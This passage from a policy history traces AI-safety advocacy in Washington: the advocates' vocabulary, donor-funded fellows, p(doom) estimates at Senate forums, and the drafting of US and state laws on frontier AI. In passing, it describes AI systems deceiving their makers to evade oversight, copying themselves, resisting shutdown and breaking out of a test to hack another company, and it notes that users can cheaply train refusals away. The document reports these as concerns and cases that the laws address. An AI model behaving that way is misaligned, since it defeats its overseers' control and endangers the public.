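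He accepted that some people in Washington would lose influence if they said everything they thought, and that newcomers with poor social or political skills might damage work already under way. But the strength of the pressure surprised him. He believed it had slowed new policy work considerably and made it harder for him to think clearly. An advocate who spends months saying only what will be well received may find it harder to remember the original worry.

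A related complaint was that advocates would not say which policies they wanted. Wasil wrote that for a while, a person could join the "Cool Kids Club" just by caring about x-risk. He wanted people to publish their views and specific goals, partly so that others could tell whether quietly building influence was achieving anything.

Wasil's own meetings only partly support his view. They suggest that an advocate could say "extinction" to a staffer in 2023 without being dismissed, which many people in the movement had doubted. They are much weaker evidence of how staffers would have received a visitor who opened with superintelligence and said humanity might soon lose control of it, because Wasil seldom did that.

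### Reasons to discount the welcome

Like García Martínez in Britain, Wasil knew that his hosts had to be polite, so he gave more weight to introductions and shared drafts, which required more of a staffer than politeness. Even these came from people who had chosen to answer an email about AI, and anyone who thought the subject was silly could have deleted it.

A commenter who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 thought that he had also been talking to the wrong people. The commenter believed that about a fifth of the members of Congress hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that those in the bottom half are the easiest to meet. By this account, their staffers see as many visitors as they can and make each one feel heard, and offices hire some staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. The commenter was astonished that Wasil had not mentioned committees or their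 chairs, since the serious negotiation over bills happens in committees.

The commenter gave no source for these proportions and admitted to having done badly in Washington. But the point about committees is correct, and Wasil agreed with it. A bill normally has to get through a committee before the full House or Senate can vote on it. The chair decides which bills the committee discusses, and many fail because nobody on the committee makes them a priority. AI bills are harder to match to a committee than most, because there is no AI committee. Wasil thought the choice could usually be narrowed to one to three committees in each chamber. His count of four allies would be much more informative if he had known how many of them worked for members of those committees.

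They also disagreed about how open Congress was. Wasil thought it had no settled opinions on AI and would consider a very wide range of ideas. The commenter agreed that people were unusually curious, but considered it almost certain that people close to the American and Chinese militaries were already pursuing AI for weapons and information warfare. On that view, a legislative assistant may be open-minded about slowing AI down while people with more power have already decided against it. Wasil was less optimistic about results, pointing out that few bills pass and that, with Democrats holding the Senate and Republicans the House, any new law would need support from both parties.

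### What he would say now

About a year after the dialogue appeared, Wasil added a review of it. He still thought it was useful, but he no longer saw much point in telling officials that AI was a big deal for national or global security, because they now believed it. He recommended clear explanations of specific dangers, above all misalignment, along with draft legislative language and memos with a specific request for a specific agency.

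The change was substantive because the security argument had begun to favor the wrong response. Wasil described Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology as making sure that the United States develops it first, so that no adversary can surprise it. An official who has learned only that AI is a security problem will probably respond that way. In Wasil's view, this approach fails for AI mainly because of misalignment. If nobody knows how to control a system, it endangers the country that builds it first too. Wasil had placed this argument low on his list in 2023.

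He still thought some tailoring was useful. He warned that appeals to "humanity" or "global society", especially from foreign organisations, do badly with officials whose job is to protect American interests, and he advised advocates to argue that any international agreement would serve those interests. He also thought that many people were too sure they knew what Republicans or Democrats believed about AI, when both parties were split. He wanted less writing aimed at winning arguments with other specialists and more for what he called a "reasonable newcomer", such as a national security expert newly assigned to find out what is going on with advanced AI.

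## How Washington insiders described the advocates

Wasil described the meetings from the visitor's side. In late 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote a series of articles about the effective altruist network in Washington. Bordelon's sources were less polite than the people Wasil met. They complained about the advocates' money and priorities as well as their manner, and better wording could have addressed only some of these complaints.

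### Fellows on a donor's payroll

Bordelon's October article was about Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

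A visitor like Wasil might get half an hour, but a fellow is in the office every day, learns which arguments the member finds convincing, and can help draft a bill. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows to work in Congress and the agencies.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the placement of fellows in government offices a conflict of interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he objected that the AI industry was putting its own people where they might write the rules for AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with Open Philanthropy's support, replied that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their ideology. That may be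 true, but a fellowship in AI policy will still attract people who already worry about AI.

Critics of the money also disagreed about its effect on policy, and their complaints did not depend on how the fellows talked. Some told Bordelon that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies now. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, by contrast, feared more regulation. In 2024 letters to federal agencies, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Cruz claimed that large AI companies were using the fellows to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". The same article cautions that officials' ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated their opinions.

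Some advocates had a separate reason to avoid the name "effective altruism" after Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, was arrested on fraud charges in late 2022. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Daniel Colson, who led the new AI Policy Institute, was trying to put some distance between himself and the movement. Colson had once helped direct a project to start an effective altruism group at every college. He still talked about the movement's main worry, but described it as "what AI lab leaders call the development of superintelligence". This wording let him use one of the forums' most alarming words while attributing it to the companies.

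### RAND and the executive order

In December Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank best known for defence research, had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the dispute over RAND's role in a letter to the think tank (2024). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order. A spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Bordelon's sources said that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

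In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday defended RAND by saying that it conducts "research and analysis on critical topics of the day" and then shares the results. Cruz answered that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. The overlap doesn't prove that RAND wrote those clauses. Anderljung and colleagues had also asked for reporting rules in July, so the White House could have found that idea elsewhere. But the overlap, together with the help that Matheny acknowledged, makes it hard to believe that RAND's contribution was merely token.

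Cruz's letter is partisan and contains at least one error. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The letter's claims about Matheny are better supported. He sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic and on Horizon's board.

If Bordelon's sources were right, RAND had brought a draft, as staffers wished Wasil had. People who write clauses for the White House rarely need to mention p(doom), so the largest influence on policy that Bordelon described had little to do with the forum manner, which annoyed people mainly in conversation.

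### Complaints about manner

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, complained that the effective altruists made abstract arguments and claimed the highest possible stakes. Hanson had shared a blog with Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed and knew the jargon, so translating it would not have answered his complaint. An advocate can make the case less abstract by describing an actual test, such as ARC Evals' attempts to find out whether a model could copy itself. The stakes are harder to change, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can mention it later or less often but cannot understate the danger without misreporting that belief.

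Others in Washington noticed a religious fervour that seemed out of place in a city of incremental work. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes some of that work. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist with two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, on AI in 2023 and 2024. She helped write a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. Kelly's office then needed a Republican to lead the bill with him, ideally one on the Commerce committee. One office replied that it was focusing on a different AI topic, another said it might co-sponsor the bill but would not lead it, and a third asked, "Can you make it cost $0?"

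Rounds eventually agreed, and the two senators introduced the bill in July 2024, but it did not pass. In May 2025 they joined Young and the Democrat Brian Schatz in introducing a version that combined it with a similar bill. The new version dropped the national strategy and appropriated no money, and by that July the committee had still not acted on it. The bill was modest, with support from both parties and no obvious opponents. Anyone who expects AI to threaten humanity within ten years will find that pace hard to accept, however calmly they speak. The complaint about fervour was therefore partly about tone and partly about a disagreement over how much time is left.

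Several researchers, who spoke anonymously, said that the advocates repeated their claims instead of supporting them with evidence. Changing the vocabulary doesn't answer this complaint and could make it worse. "Catastrophic misuse" sounds more established than "x-risk", but a listener still needs evidence that a model could help to build a weapon. Because the researchers were anonymous, readers can't tell which claims they had checked, or whether they were competing with the advocates for the same officials' attention.

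Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ted Lieu objected to the silence about harms that AI was already causing. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that May, so he evidently did not dismiss the subject, and he and Booker were arguing about priorities. Advocates could answer them by also supporting rules on present harms such as biased software, but not by finding another word for "extinction". The Senate's own agenda that autumn suggests similar priorities. Wagstaff lists nine closed forums at which senators heard from experts on AI. One covered "risks and doomsday scenarios", a blunter phrase than most advocates would have chosen, and the others dealt with subjects such as the workforce, elections, civil rights and copyright.

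Insiders also complained that the newcomers were socially odd. This can affect whether a staffer passes a request to the member of Congress, even though it is no evidence against the argument. It is also the easiest of these problems to fix, for instance by rehearsing meetings, as Wasil did.

AI company executives have had the same trouble as effective altruists. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026) described Silicon Valley and Washington as "often speaking different languages". The executives' proposals included an OpenAI paper that compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and suggested a four-day working week. Inexperience cannot fully explain the problem, because OpenAI's head of global affairs was a veteran political operative and Anthropic's head of policy had worked at the White House. Congress is also slow to act on any sweeping plan for technology. Axios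 pointed out that a company may not mind if its sweeping proposal fails, because it can later say that it warned everyone.

### The trouble with "safety"

Even "safety", the advocates' plainest word, caused trouble in Washington. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of automated systems at Delft University of Technology, decided to stop calling his work "AI safety". His decision makes sense if listeners now take the phrase as the name of a movement. Engineers were making bridges, aircraft and software safe long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and a researcher in that tradition may not want to begin every conversation by explaining the difference.

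Cruz interpreted the advocates' language differently. In his letter to RAND, he puts "safety" in quotation marks, calls the standards that the executive order had requested "woke", and treats the order as a plan to control what Americans can see and share. Much of the letter is about social media posts and Covid-19. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris had described misinformation as one of the greatest threats to democracy. Cruz quotes her and presents this as an example of the "existential threats" that she saw in AI. By the time the term "existential threat" had moved from the forums to the Senate Commerce Committee, it could also refer to false posts, and "safety" could refer to deleting them.

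Advocates who only wanted to stop a model from escaping its operators had no part in that quarrel, but they used the same word as people who did. Later campaigns were more careful about which party they were addressing. Humans First, which grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, now addresses conservatives. In *From effective altruists to MAGA*, a Washington Examiner article about the campaign, one person says of the left and the right that "our lexicon is different".

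### What Senate advisers wanted from experts

Hanson is an economist, Booker and Lieu are members of Congress, and the complaint about repetition came from researchers. Staffers take most of the meetings, but hardly any have publicly described how AI safety advocates talk, and civil servants have said even less. Two scientists who advised the Senate, Wagstaff and Serena Booth, have publicly described the job without discussing the advocates. Their accounts are more useful for understanding what a congressional office can do with an expert.

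Booth and Wagstaff went to Washington in 2023 as two of six AI fellows chosen by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Another of the six, Eoghan Stafford, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had helped define "frontier AI" that summer. Booth worked for the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. Booth's *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* starts from the point that most American laws apply whatever technology a business uses, so the United States already regulates AI, though many people think it doesn't. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for example, makes a lender explain why it turned someone down. Booth argues that this effectively rules out deep learning for such decisions, since nobody can adequately explain how the model reached them.

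Booth then looks for specific gaps. Banks increasingly rent their computing and AI models from technology companies. Five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate those suppliers. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has a large part in overseeing mortgages, is one of the two that cannot. Booth proposes giving it the power the other five have. A staffer can act on this at once, because Booth identifies an agency, the power it lacks and an existing model for the law. Hanson's complaint about abstraction would not apply to this proposal, and the staffer doesn't need an opinion about how powerful AI will become.

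Booth also points to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Before then, a bill could refer to "advanced AI" and leave much of the definition to an agency's experts. Judges now have the final say on more of these questions, so an advocate who persuades a senator to adopt a vague term takes a bigger risk than before.

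Wagstaff (2026) is more encouraging about how much outsiders can do. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, she calls Congress "hungry for technical expertise" and says that about 90 offices had openings for the association's 36 congressional fellows. She advises scientists to write a one-page brief and, if they can, deliver it in person. Wasil had reached the same conclusion halfway through his trip. She also suggests that they tell Congress which AI issues it is overlooking and which are overhyped. An advocate who can name an overhyped issue will probably be more convincing about the overlooked ones.

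Companies are also glad to brief Congress. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that their briefings supply technical knowledge Congress lacks, and that they inevitably suit the companies' interests. In one year Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them. Many of the people who could check what these companies say already work for them, at salaries Congress cannot match. This makes the fellows harder to judge, because an office that refused every expert with an outside funder might end up learning about AI mainly from the companies it hoped to regulate.

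Booth disagrees with many safety advocates about policy. In *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety*, Booth (2025) considers the view that protecting humanity requires an entirely new set of laws. Booth finds such efforts valuable but thinks the laws are "hard to write and easy to skirt", and would rather enforce and strengthen existing consumer protection laws. Courts and agencies have decades of practice with these laws, and Americans are quick to sue. The approach suits products that cheat or injure customers. It would do much less about a model that its developer lost control of before selling it, which is the case that worries advocates most.

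## Stating the probability of disaster

Rationalists tend to think anyone who warns of a disaster should also say how likely it is, and they call that probability p(doom). The term reached the Senate in December 2023, and a few months later journalists used one researcher's figure against his appointment to a government post. Some advocates who meet legislators now quote someone else's estimate or give none.

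### What the number leaves out

A p(doom) figure is a degree of belief. A weather forecaster can check a 10% forecast of rain by counting how often it rained on hundreds of days with the same forecast, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Philosophers often explain degrees of belief through betting. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should consider odds of nine to one against it fair. This test doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to settle the bet.

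Two people can also give the same figure and mean different things. Suppose Ana and Ben both say 10%. Ana means the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050, and she has already allowed for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system by then. Ben means the chance that, if someone builds AGI, people will permanently lose control of their future soon afterwards. He thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and that people would survive half of these disasters. His estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050 is therefore 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%. The period also matters. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but over a century it is about 0.1% a year.

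Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who advised the British taskforce, tried to avoid this confusion in 2023 by giving separate estimates for separate events. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that people build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build |
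| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from other mass deaths, 15% in other ways |

Christiano gave figures of 20%, 22% and 46%, any of which a reporter could have printed as his p(doom). He asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

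### Thirty seconds each

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer held the eighth of the Senate's closed forums on AI, which covered "doomsday scenarios". In the prepared text of *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), which does not mention p(doom), he promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and asked his guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power.

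Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), which relied on people in the room, reported that Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of disaster. According to Miller's fuller account in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), based on interviews with named participants, Schumer gave the seventeen guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up, but would not give his own figure. The accounts agree well enough that the story is almost certainly true, although outsiders know the answers only from the guests who chose to talk.

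Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the probability somewhere in the double digits. He told Miller that he didn't much care whether the risk was a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette (50%, 25% or about 17%), since all were "unacceptably high". Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no number and compared the risk to other hypothetical ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Omaar had addressed fears about "God-Like AI", the phrase Hogarth had used in April. Andrew Ng, an AI investor and researcher, was even more dismissive, complaining in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

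Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that several guests answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Nobody has published a list of the answers, so Russell is the only source for this pattern, and he had signed the letter calling for a pause. Zero is a strange answer from anyone, because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, a person who starts at exactly zero stays there whatever happens. The guests presumably meant that the risk was too small to bother with, which could be one in a billion or one in a thousand. If the disaster killed everyone, a risk of one in a thousand would still mean eight million deaths on average.

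Russell refused to give a probability, because "it's a decision problem" and people are "not just trying to predict the weather". His objection is a good one, since a senator who hears 22% can't tell whether the figure assumes that Congress does nothing or acts wisely. A forecaster can address this by giving two numbers. Christiano estimated a 15% chance of a takeover by AI that people build, assuming realistic efforts at prevention, and guessed that the chance would be about 50% with no effort. He admitted that "no effort" was hard to define. Even so, someone deciding whether to act needs to know the difference between these numbers more than either number alone.

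One guest told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal", while Bourgon was encouraged that senators took the subject seriously enough to ask. Schumer said afterwards that some guests had been less alarmed than he expected. His co-host Todd Young didn't want to sort risks into doomsday and not doomsday, and in the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* he asked for "not just a vocabulary but also a methodology for measuring the different risk levels". Thirty seconds is hardly enough time to explain how anyone arrived at a percentage, so the question was unlikely to produce what Young wanted.

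Like Schumer, Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, had picked up the term. She had put her p(doom) at 15% the month before, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

### Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 Christiano was about to join the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the standards agency NIST. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign. The article does not specify how many people were involved or whether the sources worked at NIST. VentureBeat asked Christiano, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the institute's director for comment, and printed no reply or denial.

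The reported objections were that Christiano's ties to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity, and that the department had rushed the hiring. VentureBeat did not mention his estimates. The closest it came was a comment from Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks but understood why NIST's scientists might be uneasy about evaluating "hypothetical risks". Nobody reported that NIST's staff had complained about his estimates, though such rough numbers would look odd at an agency that specializes in measurement.

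The Daily Beast added a number a week later, describing Christiano as a "leading AI doomer" who saw a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity, and linking these views to the controversy. The article reproduced a post on X that gave his figure as a 50% chance of "doom" once AI reached human level. He had published no estimate that high for extinction. He had put the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and his estimate closest to 50%, which was 46%, included futures in which most people survived. "Doom" could mean any of these outcomes, but The Daily Beast reported it as extinction.

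The U.S. Department of Commerce named Christiano head of AI safety in April despite his estimate of the odds of disaster. Nobody quoted in Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) mentioned that estimate. Axios described the job as testing advanced models "that pose national security concerns". Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called him "precisely the caliber of expert we need now", and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thought the choice showed a "sensible, neutral, and balanced" approach to AI risk.

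### Borrowed numbers and no numbers

An advocate can avoid Christiano's trouble by quoting someone else. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a 2026 guide for volunteers who meet legislators, includes the advice "Lead with WHO is concerned, not your own claims". Its statistics include a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", attributed to the head of Anthropic. A legislator can't easily dismiss such a figure as a crank's view, and the volunteer doesn't have to defend it. But the figure has no date and no definition of catastrophe, so it is as ambiguous as the volunteer's own would have been. A volunteer who quotes it but privately believes 60% is also being less direct than the legislator may suppose.

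The same page gives volunteers a reply to legislators who point out that experts disagree. It says experts dispute how large the risk is, from 10% to 50%, but "Even the floor is 10%". This is false, since several people at Schumer's forum said zero. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, estimated in 2017 that the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century was between 1% and 10%. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* cites that range when warning that audiences fix on the lowest number they hear. Raising the floor to 10% would help with that problem, but a staffer who checks the figure will have reason to doubt everything else the volunteer said.

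Others drop percentages. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Several of his former colleagues said much the same. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, and *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) describes growing numbers of lawmakers asking for rules. Within days, California senator Schiff's video *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind* (2026) repeated a warning from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI "could destroy humanity within a decade".

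These warnings named an outcome and a deadline, which many p(doom) figures do not, but gave the probability only as "could". That makes them easy to repeat and hard to refute, since "could" can mean a chance of one in a million or nine in ten. A senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, still told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring in "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. Giving a number of deaths did not prevent disbelief either. When Bill Gates warned that AI could lead to "a billion deaths", some senators demanded regulation and others called it fear-mongering, according to Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026).

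### The aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* also offers volunteers a comparison: "If there's a 10% chance the airplane crashes, you don't fly." The comparison correctly shows that how large a chance people should accept depends on what they stand to lose. A 10% chance of rain sounds small, but a 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million deaths on average. A passenger also doesn't have to prove that an airplane will probably crash before refusing to board it.

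The comparison also works at much lower probabilities. Fatal accidents happen about once in several million airline flights, and few people would board at a risk of 1%, or even 0.1%. The volunteer doesn't need the false claim about the minimum, because the passenger should refuse to board even at 80,000 Hours' lowest figure.

Comparing AI to an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing assumes that the estimate is credible. A passenger who hears "10%" imagines an engineer who has inspected the wings, or a record of earlier flights. A sceptical staffer feels more like someone who has heard the figure from a stranger in the departure lounge. The advocate can reply that many of the people giving these warnings built the technology, and that if half of an aircraft's engineers said 20% and the other half said zero, nobody sensible would board. I think that reply is right, but it depends on what the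 people who built AI know, so the advocate still has to produce evidence about AI that the comparison can't provide.

A passenger who stays home is also safe, and usually only misses a trip. Someone with a disease that kills a third of its victims might reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. People who expect AI to cure diseases, or expect a rival country to build it whatever America does, think humanity is more like the patient. But governments have a stronger reason to step in with AI than with aircraft, because passengers choose whether to board, and if AI developers are wrong, the disaster also kills everyone who refused the risk.

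Governments inspect aircraft and ground the ones that fail; they did not ban flight in response to crashes. PBS's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* describes Dario Amodei's proposal that AI rules be as rigorous as those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The volunteers' requests include a ban on superintelligence. To support that request, they also need to argue that no inspection available today could show such a system to be safe.

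### When a percentage is worth giving

On 5 October 2026, Coxon and two other former AI researchers testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Coxon said that "on the current path" it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this "could end in human extinction". He thus gave a probability above 50% for loss of control but none for extinction. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Because both witnesses gave probabilities, a council member could usefully ask why they differ and whether they mean the same event, which would not be possible if both had only said "could".

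Council members could also ask the companies for a probability of disaster. According to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not give one for the worst-case risk. This was awkward for Anthropic because the volunteers' notes already included its chief executive's estimate of 10–25%. The staff may have thought that no honest figure was available, but a legislator deciding how far to trust the companies' own precautions would want to know that.

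Numerical forecasts are easier to check than verbal ones, but p(doom) is among the hardest to check because nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. Officials can score the same person's forecasts of nearer events, such as the date by which a model will pass a particular hacking test. A good record on those forecasts is only weak evidence that the person is right about extinction, but it is better evidence than how confident they sound.

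The objection about false precision is harder to answer. "22%" looks calculated even with a disclaimer, and a staffer who passes it on to the member will probably drop the disclaimer. "Roughly one in three" better conveys how rough the guess is. Fear of ridicule is a weaker reason to withhold a number, because Coxon and Gates were ridiculed without giving any percentage, and Christiano's critics did most of their damage by changing the event his number referred to. If a legislator asks for a figure, an advocate should give one and state the event, the period and any assumptions about government action. Bill drafters have little use for such a figure, because laws that depend on phrases such as "foreseeable and material risk" leave the estimate to developers, regulators and courts.

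## Deception and loss of control in American law

American officials have tried four times to write into law one of the forums' central fears, that an AI system will deceive its makers and escape their control. President Biden tried in a 2023 executive order, California's legislature in two bills and New York's in one. All four texts use the same threshold of computing power, but they differ on what must happen before a company has to report to the government. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company in the summer of 2026, California's emergency office decided that the state's law did not require a report.

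### What a law needs

The usual argument on forums is that a capable system might seek power whatever its goal was, and might behave well until it could get that power. This could be true of a model that has never done anything wrong, which makes the argument alarming but leaves a prosecutor with no offense to charge.

A law has to name someone who owes a duty, usually the developer, because nobody can fine a model. It also has to describe an event that people can observe. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the form for reporting an incident must include its date, the reasons it qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could not fill in a date for a misaligned goal. Finally, a law needs a threshold so that it doesn't cover student chatbots and ordinary software crashes.

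Forum writers worry that an AI system will resist being shut down, and drafters turned that worry into a legal duty for developers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. If a model then blocked its own shutdown, the state could have argued that the developer had broken the law, without having to prove the model's intent. But the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the models "controlled by" the developer. A model that had copied itself to someone else's servers, a behavior ARC Evals had tested for, would have fallen outside that definition.

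| Text | Models covered | Deaths or damage | Main duties | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | No figure | Report training plans, security measures and test results | The White House |
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | Take reasonable care, keep an off switch, hire auditors, report incidents within 72 hours | State senator Scott Wiener; sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
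| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days | Wiener; sponsors Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Release no model that poses an unreasonable risk, report incidents within 72 hours | Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes |
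| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | Bores and Gounardes, after an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul |

The executive order set its training threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries special risks at a tenth of the order's training threshold. A compute threshold gives officials an easy way to decide which companies to question, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July 2023, but it does not measure danger.

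### The executive order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It used the term "dual-use foundation model" instead of "frontier AI". Officials already knew "dual-use" from export controls, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The definition covered large general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". Its three examples were helping amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful hacking, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

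That last example describes what forum writers call deceptive misalignment in a presidential document, but it doesn't use the word "misalignment" or include any claim about what the system is trying to do. It comes last on the list, as it does in the July paper. Experts at the think tank CNAS (2023) described all three examples as potential national security risks. They also explained that the order covered models that someone could "easily" modify because, although companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, a user can often train the refusals away for a few hundred dollars.

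The phrase has no subject, however, so it could refer to a model that evades its developer or to a fraudster who uses a model to evade a regulator. A forum reader would assume it meant the model, but an official who had never visited a forum might well assume it meant the fraudster.

The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies report their training plans, who held their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication. This list omitted deception, although the definition included it. Because the order was meant to inform the government of models'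 capabilities before any harm occurred, it also set no casualty figure and required no accident reports.

RAND reportedly helped draft the reporting rules. They lasted less than fifteen months, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a newer order, 14409, creates a category of "covered frontier models" but leaves federal oversight of them voluntary.

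### SB 1047 and the crime no human committed

States had begun writing their own versions before the order was revoked. The law blog Inside Global Tech noted that California's SB 1047 drew on concepts from the order. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 22-word statement on extinction.

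In June 2024 a committee of the California State Assembly opened its analysis of the bill with a letter in which employees of AI companies warned about loss of control and human extinction. Neither phrase is in the bill. The word "deception" appears only in the definition of an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and well-funded adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service, that is trying to break in.

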